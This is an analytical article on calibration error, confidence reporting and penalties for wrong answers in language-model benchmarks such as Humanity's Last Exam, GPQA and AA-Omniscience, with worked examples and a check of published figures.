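"Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) reports accuracy next to calibration error for the models it first tested, which helps show whether the error came from overconfidence. GPT-4o had 2.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 89%. Underconfidence in so few right answers could produce an RMS error of at most √0.027, or about 16%. Most of the 89% must therefore have come from wrong answers given with high confidence, which is close to what most people mean by hallucination. HLE's prompt requires an answer, so a model that follows the instructions can signal doubt only by giving a low confidence percentage.

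This reply gets weaker as models improve. Suppose one model states 100% on every answer, another states 0% on every answer, and both get half the questions right. Both have a calibration error of 50%, although the first is overconfident and the second is underconfident. The best models now get about half of HLE right, so readers need each model's average confidence as well as its calibration error.

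A model with a low calibration error can still make many false statements. A model that assigns 10% confidence to every HLE answer and gets 10% right has no calibration error, but it gives 2,250 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues are right that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, although HLE's early results did show confident errors. A direct measure would count the false answers a model gives when it is free to decline.

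### How much does the method change the result?

Kumaran compared several ways of measuring confidence on the same answers. Four models that answered without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, took MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.62 to 0.80 using token probabilities, 0.53 to 0.65 when the models rated their confidence on a scale of ten labels, and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave a number from 0 to 100. The token probabilities contained more information about errors than the stated numbers did, so a researcher who had only the stated numbers might underestimate how well some of these models could recognise their errors.

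Token probabilities lost this advantage with reasoning models. Kumaran tested four of them on HLE, SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test separate from GPQA. Seven comparisons had both measures available, and stated confidence was better at separating correct from incorrect answers in four of them. That fits the idea that a reasoning model's uncertainty arises well before it writes its final answer. None of the four is among today's leading models, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

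The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model reports. Gemma 4's numerical scores on MMLU-Pro were nearly all 100, but its ratings on the ten-label scale varied enough for Kumaran to analyse them. Scale AI has studied how changing the prompt affects o3 on HLE. Two laboratories' calibration figures for HLE are therefore comparable only if both used the same prompt, and preferably the same judge and group size.

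Kumaran also questions what stated confidence measures. In the experiment's second stage, where models could send or withhold their answers, stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For the reasoning models, the difference was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, including at least three of the four models on HLE.

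This alone doesn't prove much, because if a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will naturally predict its choices better than it predicts whether its answers are right. For the models without extended reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained of the ten-label ratings still predicted whether a model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (median 0.49).

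Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a model's tendency to commit to its answer, regardless of the evidence for it. This assumes that token probabilities capture most of that evidence, which is more plausible for these models than for reasoning models. If the conclusion also holds on HLE, a model could become more cautious and state lower percentages without being better at recognising which of its answers are wrong.

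A researcher with access to a model's internal activity can look for confidence there. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activity just after it had answered SimpleQA questions. The classifiers predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only about 0.66. The second result was about as good as combining the token probabilities with both kinds of stated confidence, so even full access to the model's activity revealed little more about which answers were right.

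## When does a model gain by declining to answer?

Suppose a model estimates that it has a 40% chance of being right. Whether it should answer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. GPQA and HLE do not penalize wrong answers, so answering raises the model's expected accuracy score at 40% or any other confidence above zero.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

On any test that gives each response one point or none, with none for "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Kalai and colleagues give a short proof in their 2025 preprint.

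The proof assumes that the list of plausible answers is finite and that at least one of them earns the point. The model's probabilities for these answers must then add up to at least 100%, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero.

The proof holds even if the model knows little or is poorly calibrated. It also holds for a model with a search engine, because guessing after a failed search still has a higher expected score than admitting that the search failed. The result matters even if a model is not trying to maximise its score, because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring therefore favours models that guess.

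They checked ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards. Nine, including GPQA and HLE, use all-or-nothing marking and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but saying "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points where a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

Accuracy can be misleading, as two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then after telling them that only correct answers earn credit.

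| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first run, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first run came from declining more often. Guessing raised its share of right answers by about 6 points and its share of wrong answers by 56. If its other answers stayed the same, its guesses on the questions it had declined were right less than a tenth of the time.

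Scoring by accuracy also discourages methods that reduce errors. When Kalai and colleagues had four models withhold inconsistent answers, as described in the previous section, all four lost accuracy, but their scores rose when each wrong answer carried a one-point penalty. Under that penalty, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

### How large a penalty?

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right can expect an answer to score

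p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, the examiner therefore sets the penalty at

L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
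| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint gives the right formula but mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold. The 2026 version in *Nature* uses 3. In a test that copied the penalty of 2, the threshold would be 67%. A model told to answer only when it was more than 75% confident would then score lower on average by withholding answers that had a 70% chance of being correct.

The idea is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues trace it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input. Several scoring schemes are the same rule on different scales. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the threshold for any three rewards:

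t = (abstaining − wrong) / (right − wrong)

An examiner can therefore give partial credit for abstaining instead of subtracting points for errors. With 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the threshold is again 75%. Developers can use the same rule as a training reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, which puts the threshold at 50%.

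### A thousand questions

A hypothetical model is given 1,000 questions. It has a 90% chance of getting each of 300 questions right and a 27% chance for each of the other 700. If it answers everything, it can expect 270 + 189 = 459 right answers and 541 wrong ones.

| What the model does | No penalty | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 1,000 | +459 | −82 | −1,164 | −4,410 |
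| Answers only the 300 | +270 | +240 | +180 | 0 |
| Abstains on all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, answering everything scores 459 − 3 × 541 = −1,164, which is far worse than declining every question. Answering only the 300 questions scores 270 − 3 × 30 = +180.

The model can earn those 180 points only if it can tell the two groups apart. A second model might have the same overall accuracy, 45.9%, but be equally likely to get every question right. If it answered any 300 questions, it could expect to score about −349, so its best policy is to abstain on everything and score zero.

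Low overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to determine whether a model should abstain. GPT-4o got only 68 of HLE's 2,500 questions right, but it would have scored +68 at any penalty if it could have identified those and declined the rest. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should still answer everything at a threshold of 0.75 if it is right 80% of the time, since it would score +200 on 1,000 questions.

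Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, express the score in terms of coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and the share of those answers that are wrong. On the scale used here, with selective accuracy meaning accuracy on the answered questions, their formula becomes

average score = coverage × (selective accuracy − t) / (1 − t)

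In the example, this is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.18 points per question, or 180 points in all. A model scores higher than it would by declining every question only when its selective accuracy exceeds the threshold.

Calibration also affects the score. If the first model stated 95% confidence on the 300 questions and 80% on the 700, it would answer all of them at a threshold of 0.75 and score −1,164. Raising the cut-off for answering to 90% would prevent this, because the model would then decline the 700.

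Terven and colleagues tested the value of better discrimination on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. A filter released an answer only if the model's own estimate of the probability that it was true exceeded the threshold. A selector, trained on examples of the model's right and wrong answers, made its own estimate. The researchers calibrated both on separate questions. Over thresholds of 65% and 85% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the filter answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong. The selector answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. Since both estimates were calibrated the same way, better discrimination probably explains most of the gain. On a second set, NQ-Open, the selector did better than the filter but scored below a system that never answered.

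### Lucky guesses on four options

The 27% in the example is close to the 25% a model would get by guessing at random on GPQA. If the model knew a few answers and guessed the rest at random, it would know only about 19 of the 700, and about 170 of its 189 right answers would be lucky guesses.

Accuracy scoring greatly rewards lucky guesses on four-option questions. A model that knows 100 answers on GPQA Diamond and has no idea about the other 98 scores 50.5% if it leaves them blank and about 63% if it guesses. On HLE's written-answer questions, a blind guess is almost never right, so a model loses little accuracy by declining when it knows nothing. Kalai and colleagues' proof applies to both exams, but the reward for guessing is much larger on GPQA.

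With four options, a blind guess scores zero on average if a wrong answer loses one third of a point. If the penalty is smaller, a model should never abstain on GPQA, because its best option always has at least a 25% chance of being right. If the penalty is larger, blind guessing loses points on average, but fewer on GPQA than on written answers. At a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, a blind guess loses an average of 2 points among four options and nearly 3 on a written answer. A model that never abstains would therefore look somewhat less reckless on GPQA than on HLE, even if it knew equally little about both.

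### Behavioural calibration

Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, as some human exams do. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT have subtracted marks for wrong answers, and candidates knew the rule before they started. A model might be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, since a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores zero.

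A model has what the preprint calls behavioural calibration if, for every threshold an instruction states, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. (The preprint's sentence on this has the comparison the wrong way round.) The model never has to state a percentage, which avoids replies such as being "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday, the preprint's example.

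A researcher can audit this by giving the model the same questions under several thresholds and comparing its right and wrong answers at each. As the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a behaviourally calibrated model should drop the answers that have between a 50% and a 75% chance of being right. If 90% of the dropped answers are right, the model has become too cautious. The model in the thousand-question example should answer everything when there is no penalty and only the 300 at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.9, it would expect the same score whether it answered those 300 or declined them.

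Stating the threshold also makes comparisons between models fairer. Without it, a model that answers only the 300 questions scores lower than one that answers everything if the examiner counts accuracy, and higher if the examiner subtracts 3 points per error, though neither model was told which rule applied. When each rule is stated, one model can score best under all of them. The *Nature* version calls good performance across a range of penalties "controllable abstention".

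Like ordinary calibration, behavioural calibration doesn't require discrimination. A model with a 45.9% chance of getting each question right would achieve it by answering every question at a threshold of 0.4 and none at 0.5. Current models may not manage even this. On GPQA and HLE, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed steady as penalties rose, but they failed to abstain accordingly.

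### How AA-Omniscience charges for errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, compared many models publicly using a score that penalizes wrong answers. Their test began with 6,000 short factual questions, which an AI system wrote from authoritative sources, on 42 topics including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, under instructions to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

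The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and abstentions both score zero. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so the threshold is 50%. The test also reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully right. In the thousand-question example, a model that answered only the 300 would have a hallucination rate of 30 / 730, or about 4%, while one that answered everything would have a rate of 100%.

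The penalty changed the ranking. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the 36 models in the paper, 39%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, which means it answered about 49% of the questions wrongly and scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and came first with a score of 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

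Scores have risen since. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, and the main score is now called the net score. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it is right on about 59% and wrong on fewer than 5%.

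The ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Per hundred questions, Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 would rank first if the penalty were less than about half a point per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of roughly 35%.

Artificial Analysis leaves the net score out of its Intelligence Index. The index instead gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This weighting sets no fixed confidence threshold for answering. Each right answer raises accuracy, but it also shrinks the group of responses over which the hallucination rate is calculated, so existing errors count for more. By this formula, a model with Carbon's figures gains from answering one more question if its chance of being right is above about 58%. For a model with Fable 5.1's figures, the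 break-even point is around 100%, so it would gain almost nothing by answering a question it now declines, even if it were certain of the answer. HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10% in the same index, still counts only right answers.

### Who should set the penalty?

Any single penalty is partly arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues argue that this does little harm when the instructions state the penalty, since every model then faces the same known rule, and that examiners could even choose thresholds at random. This makes the test fair to models, but a leaderboard's ranking still depends on the penalty chosen, and Carbon and Fable 5.1 would change places if it were small enough. Publishing scores at three or four thresholds would let readers use the one closest to their needs. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* adds that the abstention rate and a separate measure of calibration should appear beside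 any penalised score, because a model can abstain often without abstaining on the right questions.

Penalties may also produce models that decline too often. A model that always abstains scores zero, and Kalai and colleagues found that all four models they tested scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a developer who cared only about this score could have done better with a model that never answered. But a model can easily beat zero if it can identify even a few questions it reliably gets right, and reporting coverage would reveal a model that never answers. Excessive abstention was also rare on AA-Omniscience when it came out. Of the 36 models tested, the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

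Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a commercial version of this objection from Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield. Xing argues that if ChatGPT admitted ignorance on even 30% of questions, users would soon leave for something that sounded surer, and that estimating uncertainty would also take more computation. The extra computation can be slight, as when a model states a percentage. The prediction about users is harder to dismiss. A company can set a low threshold for casual questions or let users ask for a best guess, but it won't ship a model its customers dislike just because the model scores better on an exam.

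The hardest objection is that the harm an error does depends on how the answer is used. Inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as writing new software features. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as of December 2025, ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 100%.

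Stating the penalty solves this for an exam, where the examiner can choose one. It helps less in ordinary use, because few people who ask a chatbot about a lift will mention a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model judges the stakes correctly by itself. Such tests would require someone to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error, which the researchers admit is difficult.

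Sorting responses into right, wrong and declined also leaves out much of what a careful expert would say. A chemist who can't name a compound may still be able to rule out three candidates or say which test would settle it. GPQA and HLE give no credit for either. Penalizing errors doesn't change that, and it makes marking mistakes affect scores more. At a threshold of 0.75, a model loses 4 points when the examiner wrongly marks a right answer as an error, compared with 1 point without the penalty.

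## How well calibrated are models on Humanity's Last Exam?

Most models are badly overconfident on HLE. Their RMS calibration errors have fallen from between 73% and 89% for the first eight models to 39% for the current leader. But models now answer far more questions correctly, which would have lowered the errors even if their stated confidence had stayed near 100%.

### The first results

The organisers' paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports 2.7% accuracy and an 89% calibration error for GPT-4o, and 8.0% and 83% for o1. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error, 73%, with 8.5% accuracy. The most accurate model, o3-mini, had 13.4% accuracy and an 80% error. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini couldn't read images, so they answered only the text questions. This makes little difference to the comparison, because the other six models' errors changed by at most two points on the text questions alone.

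At such low accuracy, calibration error mostly reflects how much confidence a model states. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 were about equally accurate, so R1's lower error means it stated lower confidence.

The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, includes three later models. Claude 4 Sonnet had 7.8% accuracy and a 75% calibration error, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% and 72%, and GPT-5 had 25.3% and 50%. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error of the three, but it is unclear how much its higher accuracy explains its lower calibration error.

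### How much error follows from accuracy alone?

Three hypothetical models each answer the same share *a* of the questions correctly, and each model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is right.

The first always states 100% confidence. Its error is 1 − a, which is 92% at o1's accuracy and 45% at the current leader's.

The second always states a. Its error is zero at any accuracy.

The third draws its confidence at random, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. Since the number has nothing to do with the answer, the model's accuracy is a at every level of confidence. Its squared gap at confidence c is therefore (c − a)², and the average over all values of c is

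∫₀¹ (c − a)² dc = 1/12 + (1/2 − a)²

Here 1/12 is the variance of the random confidence, and the other term is the squared distance between its average, 50%, and the model's accuracy. The RMS calibration error is the square root:

√[1/12 + (1/2 − a)²]

A model that picks its confidence uniformly at random between 0% and 100% would have an RMS calibration error of 58% if it got nothing right, and a minimum of 29% at 50% accuracy. If its accuracy rose from o1's level to about 46%, its error would fall from 51% to 29%, even though its confidence would still be random.

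The table lists these baselines next to the published errors. The 2026 figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, and the model names for several of its entries come from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* as of May 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Published error | Error if always 100% confident | Error if confidence were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% | 55% |
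| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% | 51% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34% | 80% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% | 32% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% | 29% |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20% | 54% | 29% |
| Leader | 54.8% | 39% | 45% | 29% |

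Of the 53 leaderboard entries with a calibration error, only three have errors below the random baseline, which is the error a model would get by choosing its confidence at random. The three are o3, an entry with 19.2% accuracy and a 39% calibration error, and the second-place model.

A model can easily beat the random baseline without any self-knowledge. If it reported 50% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be 30% at o3's accuracy, compared with o3's own 34%, and under 4% at the second-place model's accuracy.

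### Scale AI's study of o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, Scale AI ran o3 and o4-mini on HLE and found calibration errors well below those of earlier models. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, investigated whether the new models were really better at judging their own answers. They used the standard HLE prompt and judge, but also reported average stated confidence, which the leaderboard omits, and repeated the test on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that all four models get almost entirely right.

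| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE confidence | HLE error | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence | GSM8K error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3-mini (text only on HLE) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |

On HLE, o1 gave high confidence to most answers, while o3 spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole scale. That spread could mean that o3's confidence tracked how likely each answer was to be right, or merely that its percentages varied. Han and colleagues tested this by keeping each model's answers but replacing its confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. With random confidence, the calibration error was 36% for o3, 39% for o4-mini, 42% for o3-mini and 45% for o1. With their own confidence, o4-mini, o3-mini and o1 had done far worse,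 and o3 had done two points better, which wasn't a significant difference.

They then divided the confidence scale into ten equal bands and plotted accuracy in each. A calibrated model's accuracy would rise from about 5% in the lowest band to 95% in the highest, but they saw no strong relation between confidence and accuracy. If o3's answers were spread evenly, each band held about 250, which gives a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points at 20% accuracy. Noise could therefore have hidden a rise of a few points, but not a steep one.

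A test on GSM8K found that o3 was simply less confident about everything. It got 96.7% of the problems right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, so it was underconfident on these easy questions, although it was overconfident on hard ones. The test used GSM8K's training questions to get more data. Models' earlier exposure to these questions was not considered a concern, because scores were already near the ceiling and a similar set called GSM1k gave similar results.

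o1's results show how little a low calibration error can mean on an easy test. It claimed near-certainty on both sets, which gave it an error of 4% on GSM8K and 83% on HLE. Anyone who had seen only the first figure would have called it well calibrated.

All four models were less confident on HLE than on GSM8K, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the models weren't completely uncalibrated. Average confidence fell by 29 points for o3 and 22 for o4-mini, but by only 7 for o1 and 4 for o3-mini, while accuracy fell by 76 to 88 points. The newer models' confidence therefore reflected the difficulty of the exam better, but a drop in average confidence doesn't help a user decide which of two HLE answers to trust.

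In earlier experiments, o3 had sometimes given low confidence for no apparent reason. For the last experiment, the researchers therefore added a phrase to the prompt asking the models to explain their confidence score as well as their answer. o3 did not give the requested explanation, but it stopped giving scores between 0% and 50% on GSM8K. Its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, with no real change in accuracy. The published results for this prompt cover only GSM8K. On HLE, where o3 was already overconfident, a similar rise in confidence would probably have made its calibration worse.

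### Some published figures don't add up

RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. That overall gap equals the average of the gaps in each group of answers, weighted by group size, and a root mean square is never smaller than the size of the average. This holds however the answers are grouped, as long as every answer is included. Yet all four HLE calibration errors in Scale AI's study are slightly below this minimum.

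| Model | Confidence minus accuracy | Published error | Published random baseline | Random baseline by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7 points | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| o4-mini | 58.9 points | 57% | 39% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 82.6 points | 80% | 42% | 47% |
| o1 | 85.0 points | 83% | 45% | 51% |

Rounding could explain the o3 figure but not the other three. The published random baselines are also four to six points lower than the values the formula gives, but drawing new random numbers for 2,500 answers would typically change the result by only about half a point.

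One possible cause is scoring code that leaves out a group of answers but still divides by the full number. If one group of 100 were missing from 2,500 answers, a constant gap of 85 points would give an error of √0.96 × 85, or 83%, which matches o1's published error. The same correction gives results within about a point of the published errors for the other three models. It fits the random baselines less well. Leaving out the group with the highest confidence would give about 38%, 40%, 43% and 48%, which is closer to the published figures than the full formula but still one to three points too high, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

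If a missing group is the explanation, most published HLE errors are too low by only one or two points, which wouldn't affect comparisons between models ten points apart. But it does matter for o3. Its 34% error is two points better than the random baseline Scale AI calculated, and seven points better than the formula's. Scale AI's baseline is the fairer comparison because it presumably came from the same code as the 34%. The entry with 19.2% accuracy and a 39% error is only three points better than the formula's baseline, so it probably doesn't beat random confidence either.

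There is a deeper conflict in o3's results. If its confidence was spread almost evenly and its accuracy was the same in every band, its error should have been about 45%:

√(0.347² + 1/12) ≈ 0.45

A calibration error of 34% is barely possible when the average gap between confidence and accuracy is nearly 35 points, and only if the gap was about the same at every confidence level. Accuracy would then have had to rise almost point for point with confidence, which contradicts a flat curve. Leaving out one group of answers reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Either o3's confidence was much less spread out than the description suggests, or one of the published figures is wrong.

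The GSM8K results contain a smaller inconsistency. With the changed prompt, o1 has 93.3% accuracy and 100% average confidence, a gap of 6.7 points, but its reported calibration error is 4%. The researchers say the new prompt didn't affect accuracy, so 93.3% may be a misprint for 96.3%.

### Two models with the same accuracy

On the current leaderboard, second and third place are 0.06 points apart in accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in third place, got 1,161 of the 2,500 questions right, or 46.44%. No whole number of right answers out of 2,500 gives the second-place score of 46.50%, since 1,162 would give 46.48% and 1,163 would give 46.52%. The second-place margin of error, ±2.00 points, is also larger than the ±1.96 that 2,500 questions would give, and would fit a run of about 2,390 questions.

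The simplest explanation is that someone entered the score and margin to one decimal place. Scale Labs appears to have done the same on its HLE-Diamond leaderboard, where the top two margins are ±3.00 and ±3.10, although 1,000 questions would give ±3.03 and ±3.08. Entries on the original leaderboard have also contained errors. The August 2025 version of *Humanity's Last Exam* gave one model an accuracy of 7.24% with a margin of ±76 points, evidently because someone had entered its 76% calibration error as the margin.

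But the leaderboard includes runs on different sets of questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has an accuracy of 24.37% and a margin of error that fit 526 right answers out of the 2,158 text-only questions. Refusals could also leave questions out of a run. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions, but that would leave about 2,275, too few to fit the second-place margin.

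Suppose that the second-place model really did skip 110 questions, and that it would have got every one of them wrong with 100% confidence. Its calibration error would then be about

√(0.956 × 0.20² + 0.044 × 1²) ≈ 29%

That is still 22 points below Gemini's. The two models may not have answered exactly the same questions, but missing questions can't explain the difference in their calibration.

### Which differences are real?

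Comparing models with similar accuracy removes most of accuracy's effect on calibration error. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within 1.3 points in accuracy, but their calibration errors were 34% and 72%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were within one point, with errors of 50% and 67%. These gaps are much too large to be noise, even allowing for the doubts about Scale's figures. They show that some models report much higher confidence than others at similarly low accuracy.

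Smaller gaps in calibration error deserve less weight. The *Humanity's Last Exam* page on Codesota, a benchmark index, lists GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both at 36.2% accuracy, and their calibration errors on the leaderboard appear to be 42% and 47%. That five-point difference is probably more than chance, but changing the prompt moved o3's calibration error on GSM8K by three times as much. Rerunning or rescoring a model seems to matter less. An earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 45.90% accuracy and a 50% calibration error in February 2026. By May, the figures were 46.44% and 51%.

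Comparisons over time are more misleading because accuracy has changed so much. Calibration error fell from 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If both models had stated 100% confidence in every answer, it would have fallen slightly more, from 78% to 54%. The newer model is much more accurate, but its calibration error is still almost as high as it would be if it stated 100% confidence every time.

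OpenAI's models show a similar pattern from GPT-5 onwards. GPT-5.4 Pro got 19 points more of the exam right than GPT-5 did, so its calibration error would have fallen by roughly 19 points if stated confidence had stayed the same. The error fell by only 12 points, which suggests that stated confidence also rose. By contrast, from o1 to o3, accuracy rose by 12 points and average confidence fell by 38, so most of that earlier improvement in calibration came from lower confidence.

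The current leader's calibration error is 39%, compared with o1's 83%, but higher accuracy alone could explain the improvement. o1 stated an average confidence of 93%. A model that stated 93% confidence in every answer and got 54.8% of them right would have an error of 38%. The leader may therefore be as confident as o1 was in December 2024. It may also be less confident on average but poor at identifying which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Calibration error alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

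The second-place model is the clearest exception, as it is much less overconfident than its rivals. Even allowing a few points for the scoring problem, its calibration error of 20% means that, given its accuracy, its average confidence can't have been much above 70%, while Gemini's could have been as high as 97%. It would have had a lower error, though, if it had stated 50% confidence on every question.

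### Can models tell their right answers from their wrong ones?

Few results measure discrimination on HLE. Scale AI's flat curve for o3 suggests weak discrimination but doesn't measure it precisely. Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, a page that collects published results, gives an AUROC of 0.614 for stated confidence in January 2026, compared with 0.5 for chance.

For a model with o3's accuracy and evenly spread confidence, an AUROC of 0.614 would correspond to accuracy rising linearly from about 9% at the lowest confidence to 31% at the highest. The margins of error in Scale AI's plot are small enough to reveal a rise that large, but the plot does not show one. If the plot is right, o3's discrimination was probably weaker than an AUROC of 0.614 implies.

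Wizwand's figures also show that calibration can improve without much gain in discrimination. A calibration method called HTC corrected nearly all of the model's overconfidence, cutting expected calibration error from 65.6% for stated confidence to 3.1%, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. At that AUROC, a randomly chosen wrong answer would still receive higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about a third of the time. HTC's Brier score of 0.09 implies that the model got about 10% of the questions right, and a model with that accuracy would earn the same score by stating 10% confidence in every answer.

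## Does choosing questions that models fail make models look overconfident?

Yes, because even a perfectly calibrated model looks badly overconfident on a test made up of questions it got wrong. HLE is close to such a test for GPT-4o, o1 and the other models used to filter its questions. The effect is weaker for later models. GPQA selected its questions by how people, rather than models, did on them.

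### A calibrated model on its own mistakes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence each time and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. An examiner who wants a harder test discards those 800 questions and asks the other 200 again. If the model repeats its answers, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. Its RMS calibration error rises from zero to 80%, although the model hasn't changed. On the 800 discarded questions, it would look underconfident by 20 points.

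According to Scale Labs' page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, calibration errors above 80% combined with accuracy below 10% are strong evidence of hallucination. The model in the example is borderline by those criteria.

The effect is smaller for a model with good discrimination. Suppose another calibrated model states 95% confidence on 800 of the questions and 20% on the other 200. It gets 40 of the first group wrong and 160 of the second, so it also makes 200 errors. When the examiner asks only the 200 questions it got wrong again, its average confidence is 35% and its calibration error is 46%.

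Choosing among answers can have a similar effect. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes systems in which one model writes several answers and another picks the one it is most confident in. With 16 candidates, confidence in the chosen answers was too high in 111 of 113 pairs of models, even after the researchers had calibrated it on individual answers. Picking the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high by luck, and the overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. HLE's contributors could likewise try several versions of a question until the models failed.

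### Repeated runs and later models

Models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the first model always gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the remaining 200 right half the time. It still makes about 200 errors on the first run, but about half of them are on questions it sometimes gets right. When the examiner asks the 200 missed questions again, the model gets about 50 right, or 25%. If the examiner keeps only the questions the model fails twice, about 150 remain, and it gets about 17% of them right on the next try. If instead every question had an 80% chance of a right answer on every run, the filter would have no effect on accuracy.

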